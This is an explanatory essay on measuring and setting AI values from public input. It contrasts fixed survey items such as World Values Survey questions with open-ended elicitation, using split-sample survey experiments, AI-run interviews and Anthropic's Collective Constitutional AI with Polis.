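# Open-ended public input as an alternative to survey items for setting AI values

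## What survey items assume and what open answers are meant to change

Companies that build AI chatbots must decide how the chatbots respond on issues where people's values differ, such as abortion, religion, or what a government owes the poor. Many researchers, and some of the companies, think the public should have a say. There are two broad ways to find out what the public wants. One is to use fixed items, which are survey questions whose possible answers the researcher wrote in advance. The other is open-ended elicitation, which means asking people to state their values in their own words, in writing, speech or conversation.

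Researchers usually measure the values of an AI model with fixed survey items. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) lists 25 studies that gave standard questionnaires to language models, the systems behind chatbots. In 22 of them, the model had to pick an option or give a score. Other projects collect open-ended input from people. For example, people wrote out how they wanted an AI to behave for the PRISM dataset, and members of the American public wrote and voted on rules for a model in Collective Constitutional AI. The hope is that free answers preserve differences between people that a list of options erases. Whether they do depends partly on how a list of options changes an answer, and partly on what happens to a free answer before it reaches a model.

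### From opinion polls to a test for AI

By early 2023 chatbots were already giving opinions. DeepMind's Sparrow, for example, opposed the death penalty. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared such opinions with those of the American public. The team saw little promise in fully open questions, because the answers could be almost anything and would be hard to analyse. Pollsters had handled the same problem with people by using multiple choice, so the team built a dataset, OpinionQA, from 1,498 questions in 15 Pew Research Center polls. It included the answers of the American public and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats or people over 65. The team put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. On most topics the models' answers matched the public's about as closely as Democrats' and Republicans' answers on climate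 change match each other.

Three months later, *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen et al., 2023), from a team at Anthropic, did the same for the world. It introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions. Most came from Pew's international polls, and 353 came from the World Values Survey, an academic project that has asked people around the world about their beliefs since 1981. The team said it chose multiple choice partly because the answers can be "scored objectively". Their model's answers most resembled those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. The model also favored single options far more heavily than any public did. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of the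 Americans polled and 83.08% of the Russians had chosen the economy.

The models in both studies are long out of date, but the procedure is still in use, and one question is enough to show how it works.

### One question in two countries

In Question 111 of the seventh wave of the World Values Survey (2017 to 2022), the interviewer reads out two statements about the environment and the economy and asks which comes closer to the respondent's own view. One puts the environment first, "even if it causes slower economic growth and some loss of jobs". The other puts growth and jobs first, "even if the environment suffers to some extent". The interviewer may use the code "Other answer" only if the respondent volunteers something else, and must not read out the codes for "don't know" and refusals.

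In Germany, 969 of 1,528 respondents chose protecting the environment and 419 chose economic growth, according to the World Values Survey's *Protecting environment vs. Economic growth (Q111)* (2023). Another 70 gave some other answer, 49 did not know and 21 gave no answer. In the survey's file for Egypt, more respondents chose growth (657 of 1,200) than the environment (380), while 22 gave some other answer, 137 did not know and 4 gave no answer. These are raw counts, which researchers normally weight to correct for who ended up in the sample.

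To turn counts into a distribution, a researcher divides the number of people who chose each option by the number who gave an answer the researcher treats as valid. If only the two statements the interviewer reads aloud are valid answers, 69.8% of respondents in Germany chose the environment and 30.2% chose the other statement. In Egypt, 36.6% chose the environment and 63.4% chose the other statement.

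Researchers also need a distribution of answers from the model. Santurkar and colleagues showed each model the question with its options labelled A, B, C and so on, and recorded the probability that the model would write each letter next. They excluded the option to refuse and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to one. Other researchers ask a model the same question many times and count the answers.

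What remains is to compare the two distributions. A simple measure is the total variation distance:

d(P, Q) = ½ × Σ |P(o) − Q(o)|

Here P(o) is the share of people who chose option o, Q(o) is the share of the model's answers for o, and the sum runs over all options. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no option in common. If a hypothetical model picks the environment 90% of the time, the two differences for Germany are both 0.202, so the distance, which is half their sum, is also 0.202.

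| | Environment first | Growth and jobs first | Distance from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model | 90% | 10% | 0 |
| Germany | 69.8% | 30.2% | 0.20 |
| Egypt | 36.6% | 63.4% | 0.53 |

On this item, the model is closer to Germans than to Egyptians. Averaging such distances over a few hundred questions gives a ranking of whose views the model most resembles. Other researchers apply the same logic with different distances, such as the Jensen-Shannon distance from information theory, which Durmus and colleagues used.

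### From measurement to target

When the distance between an AI model's answers and a population's survey answers can be measured, people may try to reduce it. The spread of the population's answers then becomes a distributional target, the pattern that the model's answers should match. Santurkar and colleagues described OpinionQA as a probe and warned developers against optimising for it indiscriminately, partly because exactly matching the views of the American public might not be desirable.

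Later work more openly treats survey answers as a standard for models. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) takes 4,500 human answer distributions from three surveys, including the World Values Survey, as the standard that models should approach. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) treats the survey distributions as ground truth. *Toward a Benchmark of How AI Values Diverge From Human Values*, a 2026 post by a researcher, goes further. It proposes a scheme, not yet fully working, in which regulators would continuously put World Values Survey questions to commercial models and could then ask the companies whether their systems fit a given country's values.

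*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) illustrates current practice well. The researchers put 101 questions based on the World Values Survey to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, and compared the answers with those of people in 13 countries. They asked each question in four ways: on its own in the local language, after telling the model that its user came from the country, with a request to answer as a person from there, and with a request to predict what such a person would say. For three of the four models, prediction brought the answers closest to the human ones. GPT-5.4's average distance from the human answers was 0.343 when it answered in English with no country mentioned, and 0.270 when it was asked to predict. Claude's results barely changed, however the researchers introduced the country. Gains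 were largest on religion, gender roles and work, and smallest on trust in institutions and on democracy.

The study excludes some answers and some questions from its comparison. The researchers dropped every code that meant a respondent had given no substantive answer, and every case in which the model hedged or refused. For Gemini, in the prediction form, that left 79.0% of the questions. They also chose questions that apply across countries and cut those that mention local institutions or communities.

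The study's 21,008 responses also work out to exactly one for each combination of question, country, form and model, and a single answer cannot match a spread of answers. On a question that splits like Germany's, a model that answers "environment" is 0.30 from the public, which is as close as it can get, while a model that answers "growth" is 0.70 away. Under this scoring, a model does best on a two-way question by giving the majority answer.

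Repeated sampling removes that limit but creates another problem. Libovický asked four small open models 143 questions from the same survey and varied how they answered. When one Mistral model reasoned before answering and its answers were sampled repeatedly, it came about as close to the American averages as other Western countries do. When the same model always gave its most likely wording, it was further from Americans than Iranians are. Libovický also tested whether the answers correlate with one another as people's do, which the usual distance measures ignore. For instance, someone who wants a larger role for religion in society is more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. The Mistral setup that had come closest to the American averages did badly on this test. Its pattern of correlations was 1.62 from the American one, while the distances between human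 populations ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. Its answers were also correlated far too strongly. A model can therefore reproduce the survey percentages without producing any set of answers that resembles an actual respondent's.

That problem is on the machine's side, and better sampling or better models may fix it. A separate problem on the human side would remain even if a model matched every distribution perfectly.

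### Sorting, ranking and scoring

Sociologists have a word for what happened to the Germans and Egyptians above. Espeland and Stevens (1998), in *Commensuration as a Social Process*, define commensuration as "the comparison of different entities according to a common metric". Prices do this to goods, and exam marks do it to pupils. Espeland and Stevens treat it as an everyday tool of rational decision-making and also as a form of power, since whoever picks the metric decides which differences will show. There are political stakes, too, in declaring that something cannot be measured this way. (Philosophers disagree about whether values without a common measure can be compared at all.)

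Survey items can sort, rank or score, and these operations are easy to confuse. The World Values Survey uses all three. Sorting puts answers into unordered categories, as when respondents say whether they are religious, not religious or atheist. Ranking puts things in order, as when respondents choose the most important and second most important of four aims for the country, such as economic growth and strong defence. Their choices don't show how much more important the first aim is to them than the second. Scoring gives each answer a number on one scale, as when respondents rate the importance of God in their lives from 1 to 10. Only scores can sensibly be averaged or used to say that one person is twice as far from the middle as another.

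Scoring is full commensuration. Ranking is a weaker form because it needs a common yardstick but no units. Sorting alone is not commensuration, but it makes counting possible. Two statements in the same bin each count as one, and whatever set them apart is lost. Mennicken and Espeland (2019) argue in *What's New with Numbers?* that all measurement rests on an earlier classification, an agreement on what is being measured. In a fixed survey item, the researcher settles that classification before the respondent answers.

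Researchers often have decent reasons for moving from one operation to the next. Santurkar and colleagues avoided total variation because it ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a population answers "a great deal", a model that says "a fair amount" and a model that says "not at all" are both at the maximum distance of 1, although the first is plainly nearer. So they numbered the options from 1 to 4 and used the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. Dividing by the longest possible move, 3, gives distances of 1/3 and 1. This is an improvement, but it assumes that neighbouring options are all equally far apart, which no respondent said. Where the last option was something like "neither", they gave it the average of the other numbers, which places a person who rejected both sides of a question halfway between them.

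Question 111 also went from sorting to scoring. The Quality of Government Institute at the University of Gothenburg publishes a variable, *Protecting environment vs economic growth (%)*, that gives the percentage of replies in each country that put the environment first. The higher the figure, the more a country "prioritizes" the environment. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) scored a model in a similar way. They asked GPT-4o 15 World Values Survey questions, at least ten times each, took the average or most common answer, and showed the results to Indian and American volunteers as a bar chart of the AI's values. They acknowledged that nobody yet knows how to capture such values, and said the chart was meant to make users think. It had that effect, and people relied on the AI about 20% less.

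### A river that is a relative

In this invented example, an interviewer comes to a woman's door and reads out Question 111. She lives beside a river and believes that it is literally her relative, not a resource. She has duties to it, as she does to her aunt, including respect and occasional visits. She also fishes in it, because she believes relatives feed each other.

Nothing on the interviewer's sheet can record that:

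- "Environment first" files her with people who think that nature is a valuable good and that it deserves more weight than jobs. She does not think of the river as a good to be weighed.
- "Growth first" is worse still.
- "Other answer" is available if she speaks up, but the code says only that she said something else. It puts her together with the man next door who said "both equally" and the woman who said "it depends on the jobs".
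- "Don't know" is false. She knows exactly what she thinks.
- "No answer" is false as well, since she gave one.

The interviewer cannot help her either, because the survey's instructions are to read each question exactly as written and avoid rephrasing or clarifying it. She cannot find out what "the environment" is supposed to include, or whether her family is part of it.

Her objection to the question is a category difference, which is a disagreement about which concepts or beings are at issue rather than about how much weight a shared concept deserves. Two Germans who chose opposite statements in 2018 may disagree sharply, but quite possibly both assume that there is an environment and an economy, and that one must sometimes give way to the other. A percentage describes their disagreement well but cannot describe hers, because she does not accept that assumption.

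The first statement may come closer to the woman's view, but an analyst who takes her to be giving the environment an enormous weight will make wrong predictions about her. A person who put near-infinite weight on protecting the river would want nobody to fish in it. Suppose a company offers to dam the river and restore a larger wetland elsewhere. Someone who values nature highly might accept if the wetland is good enough, but for the woman in the example it is like an offer to replace her aunt. An AI model that has learned only that 70% of people put the environment first will get her case wrong when it advises on such a project.

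Her view is also misrepresented when the survey results are compared with a model's answers. If the interviewer ticked "environment", her answer counts as evidence for a view she does not hold. If the interviewer wrote "other" or "don't know", a researcher who counts only the two statements drops her, along with 9.2% of the German sample or 13.6% of the Egyptian. Rescaling the remaining answers to 100% has the same effect as assuming that the people dropped would have split like everyone else. Not every study drops them. GlobalOpinionQA kept "don't know" as an option for at least some questions, but that answer would still misstate her view.

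Question 111 cannot show how common such people are, since the 70 Germans and 22 Egyptians who gave another answer might include several or none. Her problem is also arguably with this list of options rather than with lists in general. A researcher who had already heard of her view could add a statement about rivers as kin, and the next survey could count who agrees. The World Values Survey's designers do some of this. For the English item on confidence in "churches", they instruct national teams to substitute mosques, temples or whatever fits. But this only renames a category the designers already had. A fixed item can include any category its author has thought of, but someone else has to supply the others.

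### Why researchers keep using fixed items

The case for fixed items is strong, partly because they make answers comparable. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that the World Values Survey covers 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each, and is translated into every language that at least 15% of a population speaks as a first language. All respondents answer the same questions. The rule against rephrasing can be hard on respondents, but if every interviewer explained "the environment" in their own way, a difference between German and Egyptian answers might come from the explanations. Comparability is still imperfect, because most interviews were face to face but some countries, including Australia and the United States, used web forms, post or telephone.

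The survey also draws people at random, by household, and asks for their age, schooling and other details, so a researcher can say whom the answers represent and correct for missing groups. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) considers speech, daily interactions and scenario-based decisions as other sources of evidence about values. It rejects them for comparing countries because they do not yet have the coverage, shared structure or respondent details this requires. Collecting many statements from people who chose to visit a website would not fill those gaps, even if the statements were moving.

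Survey items can also be repeated. The survey keeps most questions and their translations from wave to wave, so a change in the figures is more likely to reflect a change in people. A second laboratory can run the same 101 questions on next year's models to check the result.

Survey items also save money once the fieldwork is done. The fieldwork is not cheap, and the World Values Survey recommends interviewers with at least three years' experience. But each answer is a single digit that nobody has to read or interpret, and anyone can reuse it. Durmus and colleagues could compare a model with people in dozens of countries without surveying anyone new.

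Fixed survey items also let respondents classify themselves, an advantage that critics of surveys tend to overlook. The Egyptian who chose growth and jobs heard both statements and picked one. With an open answer, somebody else later decides what the respondent meant, and the respondent usually never learns what that person decided.

Comparing distributions of answers can also reveal when a model is caricaturing a group. Durmus and colleagues asked their model how a Russian would judge sex between unmarried adults. It put 73.9% on "morally unacceptable", whereas about 31% of actual Russians gave that answer and 42.1% found it acceptable. The model also wrote an eloquent paragraph about traditional Russian values, and without the percentages, readers might not have noticed the caricature.

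### Five steps from a statement to a model

The woman by the river needs a question that she can answer in her own words. Suppose a project on AI values asks her one, and she says: "The river is my relative. An AI should not talk about it as a resource." The project now has a record of her view, which Question 111 could not have given it. Using her answer to change how a model behaves takes five steps: asking, sorting, merging, selecting and training. A fixed item asks and sorts at the same time, while an open question leaves the sorting until later. At each step, a person or software can remove what was distinctive in her statement to make it comparable with other people's.

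1. Asking. A project chooses a question and puts it to people. If the question already speaks of trade-offs or of "managing natural resources", many will answer in those terms and leave their own unspoken.
2. Sorting. Human coders or a language model assign each statement to a category, often from a codebook, a list of categories with definitions. Her sentence can land under "environmental protection", and from then on it counts as one more vote for that.
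3. Merging. Analysts combine statements that seem to say the same thing, or work out one result from many answers, such as a percentage or a list of rules (this is aggregation). "The river is my relative" and "rivers should be kept clean" can become a single rule about respecting nature, which both speakers might accept and which has no relatives in it.
4. Selecting. The project keeps some statements and drops others, by vote, by a threshold of agreement or by an editor's judgement. A view that few people hold, or that most people find puzzling, can fail here even if it reached this point word for word.
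5. Training. Developers turn what is left into a signal that changes the model, for instance through a constitution, a written list of principles, or through a reward model, which is trained on human judgements and gives each AI response a single number. In that number, a response that treats the river as kin and a response that merely praises its scenery can come out the same.

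## Experiments that compare open and closed questions

Survey researchers were testing how answer lists affect people's responses long before anyone gave such lists to a chatbot. They usually run split-sample experiments, in which they randomly divide respondents into comparable groups, give each group a different form of the same question, and compare the answers. If the groups answer very differently, the form of the question is the likely reason.

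### What people want from a job

In 1979 the sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser published several experiments of this kind. In one, they asked Americans what they would most prefer in a job. Some respondents answered in their own words, and coders sorted the answers afterwards. Others received a card with five options and picked one. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, report the results:

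| What respondents most wanted | Picked from the card | Said in their own words |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 12.4% | almost the same |
| No danger of being fired | 7.2% | almost the same |
| Short hours, lots of free time | 3.0% | somewhat lower |
| Chances for advancement | 17.2% | 1.8% |
| Important work, a feeling of accomplishment | 59.1% | 21.3% |
| Satisfaction, liking the job | not on the card | 17.0% |
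| Pleasant or enjoyable work | not on the card | 15.4% |
| Work conditions | not on the card | 14.9% |

Nearly 60% of the open answers fitted none of the five options. Yet almost nobody who got the card objected to it, and all but 1% of them picked something on it. From the card alone, a researcher would conclude that most Americans agree about what matters in a job. A developer who used those figures as a distributional target would train a model to put accomplishment first almost three times as often as people did when they spoke for themselves. (Even that comparison depends on the coders, who matched "a feeling of accomplishment" with open answers about "stimulating work".)

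The card also changed the differences between groups. Men were more likely than women to pick pay and advancement from the card, but the open answers showed no such difference.

These results could be due to a bad list, so Schuman and Presser ran two more experiments with a new list built largely from the open answers. Although they had heard hundreds of people's views, the new list covered only 58% of what people said in the open version, and the two forms still gave different percentages for the five categories they shared. Adding the missing view to the next survey might help someone like the woman by the river, but the revised list can still leave out many other answers.

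### Why an "other" box rarely helps

Most questionnaire designers know that their lists are incomplete, so they add a box for anything else. In 1987 Schuman and Jacqueline Scott tested this approach by asking Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. One form was open. The other deliberately listed four problems that people rarely bring up themselves (the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion and pollution) and told respondents that they could name a different problem if they preferred. Only about 2% of the people who got the open form named any of the four, but about 60% of the people who heard the list chose from it.

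Krosnick and Presser (2009), in *Question and Questionnaire Design*, cite this work when they warn that an "other" option is generally ineffective because respondents tend to stick to the listed choices. Their account of how people answer surveys suggests a reason. To answer carefully, people have to interpret the question, search their memory, form a judgement and put it into words, so many settle for the first answer that seems acceptable. A list offers several acceptable answers, while choosing "other" still requires all of those steps. Krosnick and Presser add that if a list omits things many people would have mentioned, even the ranking of the remaining options can change.

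In the World Values Survey, 4.6% of German respondents volunteered some other answer to the question about the environment and the economy. That figure therefore probably undercounts the people whom neither statement suited.

Asking people to check how a researcher has classified their answers runs into a similar problem. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot sorted people's open answers into categories during the interview and asked whether it had understood them correctly. When it proposed a category for the problem they considered most important, 95.9% said yes. Human coders who read a sample of the answers agreed with the chatbot only 79.7% of the time. Respondents chose "none of the above" in under 5% of cases, whereas the coders applied it in 10% to 40%, depending on the question. People tend to say yes, and that is easy to do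 when a polite chatbot proposes a category that is nearly right. A project could therefore let every participant confirm their category and still misclassify many of them.

### What open questions miss

Open questions also have failings. In another of Schuman and Presser's experiments, 61.5% of respondents picked "to think for themselves" from a list of things that prepare children for life. Without the list, only 4.6% gave an answer that coders could put in that category. The percentages fit two explanations. The list may have led people to pick an answer that didn't reflect their own views, or most people may want children to think for themselves but find it too obvious to mention or express it more specifically.

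If a company asks the public how a chatbot should behave, few people will write that it should not help anyone poison their neighbour, but that doesn't mean they would find such help acceptable.

People can also limit their answers to an open question because they guess what sort of answer the researcher wants. Krosnick and Presser describe an experiment in which far fewer people named crime as the nation's most important problem on an open form than on a closed form that listed it. Respondents to the open form presumably left crime out because they thought of it as a local problem, while those given the closed form could see from the list that it counted.

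Critics also worry that open questions favor whatever is easy to recall, such as last night's news, and people who are good with words. The political scientist John Geer tested both worries, with fairly reassuring results. *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?* (Geer 1988) found that almost everyone answers open questions, and that the few who skip them seem uninterested in the subject rather than unable to reply. A later experiment, *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* (Geer 1991), supported the view that open comments on the whole reflect people's important concerns. But a high response rate doesn't show that people can say all they mean, since someone who writes "respect nature" because the longer thought is hard to put into words still counts as having answered.

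In a passage quoted by Rosenfeld Media, a publisher of books on design, Schuman and Presser say that their results do not strongly support the superiority of open questions, but that dropping them altogether would be a serious mistake. Kalton and Schuman report Schuman and Presser's indirect evidence that closed questions with a well-made list of answers sometimes classify people more accurately. Schuman and Presser wanted researchers to compare the two forms systematically when developing new questions about values, and research on AI values is roughly at that stage.

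Surveys nevertheless came to rely on closed questions. In the "Wiki surveys" section of his textbook *Bit by Bit*, the sociologist Matthew Salganik argues that this happened because closed questions are much easier to use, not because anyone proved that they measure better. He and Karen Levy built a hybrid, the wiki survey, in which people choose between pairs of ideas and can add ideas for others to judge. New York's mayor's office started one with 25 ideas for a greener city. Over about four months, 1,436 people took part and submitted 464 more. Eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas came from participants. This shows that the office's list had left out things people wanted, though the result is less impressive than it sounds because participants submitted nearly 19 ideas for every one of the office's.

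### Interviews by a language model

Language models have made it easier to ask thousands of people follow-up questions at once, as in Anthropic's mass interviews, whereas a simpler project like PRISM gives people a text field. Researchers have begun to test whether these follow-up questions produce better answers.

In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a text-chat interview with either a trained but non-expert human or a small AI model running on the researchers' own machines. The interviews took about as long in both groups, but the AI asked more than twice as many questions and drew about 65% more text from each student. Both groups were interviewed, so the study cannot show whether a conversation reveals anything that a form would miss.

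The experiment by Barari and colleagues comes closer. In July 2024 they surveyed 1,800 Americans on a chat platform and randomly assigned them to standard questions without follow-up, to the chatbot that checked its categories, or to a chatbot that asked them to say more. The questions covered the country's most important problem, the economy, news sources and work. On the two opinion questions, requests to say more made answers clearly more specific and more likely to include reasons, according to human coders who did not know which version each respondent had received.

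The researchers also looked for signs of new ideas by measuring how much each person's word choice differed from everyone else's. Follow-up questions did not increase this measure, and sometimes lowered it. People seem mostly to have added detail to what they had already said. But these are averages over about 600 people per group, so a few participants with unusual ideas would hardly affect them. The chatbot, built on GPT-3, was also primitive by current standards and could ask only one follow-up per question.

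Sessions with the chatbot that asked follow-up questions lasted six minutes on average, compared with three for the standard questions. In one of the follow-up groups 88 people gave up, compared with 43 in the group without follow-ups. If the people who give up are the ones who find writing hard, longer interviews leave a sample that is more articulate than the public.

It is also unclear whether an AI's improvised follow-up questions work better than a good list prepared in advance. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, cites one study in which GPT-4's questions drew answers with less depth than a fixed list did, and two others that suggest model-written follow-ups can help.

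*AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Lang and colleagues, 2026) is the most ambitious study. In autumn 2025, an AI interviewed people in Germany about migration for around ten minutes, by voice or typed chat. The same people then answered all the migration questions from a major German election survey. The researchers analysed data from 571 of the 1,039 people who started, because many others dropped out or mistyped their ID numbers.

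On the survey's 11-point scale, where 11 means restricting immigration, supporters of the centre-left SPD averaged 5.2 and supporters of the liberal FDP about 6.5, a modest gap. In the interviews, however, social cohesion took up 19% of what SPD supporters said about migration and only 9% of what FDP supporters said. FDP supporters typically began with the labour market. Wuttke and colleagues conclude that people with similar scores can have different "mental models" of an issue. This is plausible, and useful for anyone who wants an AI to discuss migration sensibly with both groups. But the comparison is between party averages, so it doesn't establish that two individuals with the same score think differently. Everyone also did the interview before the survey, which may have affected their survey answers.

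To get these percentages, Wuttke and colleagues cut the transcripts into 16,034 pieces. A language model and trained researchers sorted each piece into one of 12 topics, such as housing or border security, and one of 10 types of argument. When the team compared the parties' topics, it left out the pieces labelled "other". Interviewees therefore didn't have to choose from a list, but their answers were still fitted to one during the analysis. If someone had rejected the concept of "migration", perhaps because her people had moved through that land since before there was a border, her answer would most likely have been labelled "other" and left out of the comparison.

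A large majority of participants said the conversation captured their views much better than the survey did. Yet many would prefer a standard survey next time, especially those who had typed. Answers also grew shorter after about the tenth exchange. People who spoke produced about 609 words on average, compared with 300 for people who typed, so voice may help those who struggle to write. But voice caused more technical problems, and most participants who could choose picked chat.

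### A month of chat against 57 questions

In all these studies, people knew that a researcher wanted their opinions. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, used a less direct method. Twenty people in their twenties, mostly students and young professionals from the researchers' own networks, chatted for about a month with Day, an AI companion that ran on Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers instructed Day to behave like a curious friend, without mentioning values. Participants talked about work, food, video games and their friends, and sent an average of 159 messages each.

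The same people filled in a questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who holds that 19 basic values are found in all cultures. They include achievement, tradition and care for nature. The questionnaire has 57 statements, three for each value, such as "It is important to them to care for nature". Respondents rate each statement from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). A language model then read each person's chats and filled in the same questionnaire on that person's behalf.

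The model gave the same rating as the person 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. Rolling a die would match exactly 17% of the time and come within one point between a third and half of the time, depending on how extreme the person's ratings were. Across the 19 values, the correlation between the two profiles was about 0.58, where 1 would mean that the values were in the same order in both. Yun and colleagues call this moderate agreement, which seems fair.

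Results for individual values varied widely around the average. On independent thinking, the model came within one point 74.6% of the time, but a statistic that corrects for chance agreement was only 0.01, meaning almost no agreement beyond chance. This can happen when nearly everyone rates a value highly, because a model can then come close by guessing high for everyone. The statistic was highest for humility (0.48) and achievement (0.41).

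Some errors came from what participants left out of their chats. One man rated the security and stability of his country 5 out of 6, but the model gave it a 2 because he had never brought it up. When he read the model's explanation, he began to think the model was right. Another man rated care for nature a 6 and the model gave it a 2, although he had talked about meditation and expected this to count. Open survey questions suffer from the same omissions, but here the model also gave a persuasive explanation for its scores. In a blind comparison, 15 of the 20 participants thought the profile from their own questionnaire represented them better, and 5 preferred the one from their chats.

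Another part of the study compared the two kinds of evidence more directly. A model wrote answers to five questions in each participant's name, such as what the wealthy owe society. One version used the person's chats and another used only the 19 scores from the questionnaire. Participants rated how much each answer was like them, again from 1 to 6, without knowing which was which. On questions that participants had written themselves, the chat version averaged 4.83 and the questionnaire version 4.62. On wealth, the questionnaire version was ahead, 4.85 to 4.80. The chat version had the advantage of copying people's style, which also affected the ratings. Such small gaps mean little with only 20 participants, but they give little support to the expectation that a month of someone's own words would easily beat 19 scores.

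### Missing topics and missing categories

Split-sample experiments are good for finding missing topics because coders can count the open answers that don't fit the list. In the job experiments, these made up between 42% and nearly 60% of the open answers. A category difference is harder to detect because it can be present even when an answer fits the list.

Suppose the woman who regards the river as her relative had taken part in the study with Day. She would probably give "It is important to them to care for nature" a 6, and a model that had read her chats about visiting the river probably would too. Yun and colleagues would record an exact match, but neither rating would show that she was talking about family. The model scored the chats only on Schwartz's nineteen values, so it could not have recorded a twentieth, however clearly someone expressed it.

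None of these studies was designed to test for category differences. The closest thing to evidence comes from interviews in which Yun and colleagues let participants argue with their scores. Some participants disputed the concepts in the questionnaire as well as the numbers. The model had rated one woman 6 on avoiding shame because she had described herself as embarrassed to exist, but she had given herself a 3 because she doesn't much care what others think of her. Another participant distinguished the shame he inflicts on himself from humiliation in front of others, which the model had treated as the same thing. A third struggled with the statement about a "secure and stable" country because she thought a society should be energetic instead.

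A proper test would need questions that people with the same survey score should answer differently, depending on what they think is at stake. In the river example, one such question is whether to accept a dam in exchange for a larger wetland. Researchers could give one model a person's survey answers and another model the person's own words, ask both to predict the person's reply, and check the predictions with the person. The comparison of answers written in participants' names is nearly this test, but its questions about wealth and community were not chosen to distinguish people who have the same score but different concepts.

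## Rules written and voted on by the public

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, asked about a thousand Americans to write and vote on rules for an AI model, then trained a model on the result. It ran this project, Collective Constitutional AI, with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that works on public input into AI. The team published the votes, its code and a table of the sentences it had merged, so anyone can follow people's statements through all five steps, from asking to training.

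### How a written rule trains a model

Anthropic had already developed a method called Constitutional AI, in which people write principles instead of judging an AI's responses one by one. During training, a chatbot writes two responses to the same prompt, and another model picks the one that better fits a principle, such as "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive". Developers use many of these choices to train a reward model, and then train the chatbot to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

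The method suits open-ended public input unusually well because the grader works from ordinary sentences. A participant's sentence could in principle be used in training exactly as she wrote it.

Claude's constitution at the time had 58 principles, which Anthropic's employees had compiled partly from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Collective Constitutional AI used the same training method with a different list of principles.

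### Who wrote the rules

For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), a survey company recruited 1,002 adults who resembled the US population in age, gender, income and geography, though its tools did not allow matching by race. Participants also had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months, because pilots without this filter had produced confused and off-topic submissions. The team assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. That seems optimistic, because many people who had heard of ChatGPT had not both read about it and discussed it, and people who ignore technology news may well have different ideas about what an AI is.

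Participants used a modified version of Polis, an open-source program for large online discussions. They saw one statement at a time under the heading "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" and chose "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure". Before they could add a statement of their own, they had to vote on at least 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer than 30. This reduced duplicates and nonsense, but nearly everyone had therefore read about 30 sample rules before writing one. Schuman and Scott found that even a short list can steer people's answers.

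The researchers wrote 21 seed statements to give the earliest participants something to vote on. Seven drew on Anthropic's existing constitution. Others covered more contested topics, such as free speech, the needs of marginalised communities, and historical injustices. Huang and colleagues think the seeds are unlikely to have made a material difference, because participants' own statements soon outnumbered them.

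The final list gives some reason for doubt. Nine of the 21 seeds are recognisable in it, several almost word for word, and five of those nine came from Anthropic's constitution. These seeds may have been popular ideas that participants would have written anyway. None of the eight seeds that the team had labelled potentially controversial is in the final list, although one rule about conspiracy theories comes close.

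### What the moderators removed

Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes per person. The paper gives an average of 34 votes per person, but that is the average per submitted statement. Moderators then cut the statements to 275.

CIP alone moderated the statements, using criteria the team had set in advance. It removed statements that were duplicate, nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand, as well as some that the training method could not implement. Where possible, the moderators reworded a statement instead of deleting it. For example, "Never sexually harass" became "The AI should never sexually harass users."

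Many of the removed statements were probably repetition or noise, but the paper does not break the removals down by reason. The team excluded one statement, "The AI should report illegal activity", because the model had no way to report anything. That was true of a chatbot in 2023, but is less obviously true of AI agents that can act on websites. Whoever wrote the statement also seems to have thought that an AI owes something to people outside the conversation, and a moderator could have kept that idea even if the model could not report anything.

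Moderators make the same kind of decision when they call a statement a duplicate. The woman who regards the river as her relative might have written "An AI should not talk about rivers as resources." If a moderator had called this a duplicate of "The AI should care about the environment", nobody could have voted on it.

### How Polis scores a statement

Polis dates from 2012, and its best-known early use was in Taiwan. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe a 2015 discussion there about whether and how Uber should operate. Close to 2,000 people took part, and about 100 of them wrote nearly 200 comments, of which moderators kept 98. Voters split into a group that favoured Uber and a group that opposed it. The opponents rejected the claim that taxi drivers "have bad manners" but did not dispute that taxi services could improve. Nearly everyone supported a comment that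 called on the government to respond to the challenge from Uber by raising the standard of taxis. Small and colleagues argue that a poll with fixed questions could easily have missed this agreement, and the example supports them, since the participants themselves found a wording that divided them less than the obvious one.

The software finds groups from votes alone. It records each agreement as +1, each disagreement as −1 and each pass as 0, and fills in each missing vote with the average vote on that statement. Principal components analysis, a statistical method, then compresses the table of votes into a two-dimensional map, where people who voted alike are close together. A clustering algorithm looks for two to five groups on the map, and in Collective Constitutional AI it found two.

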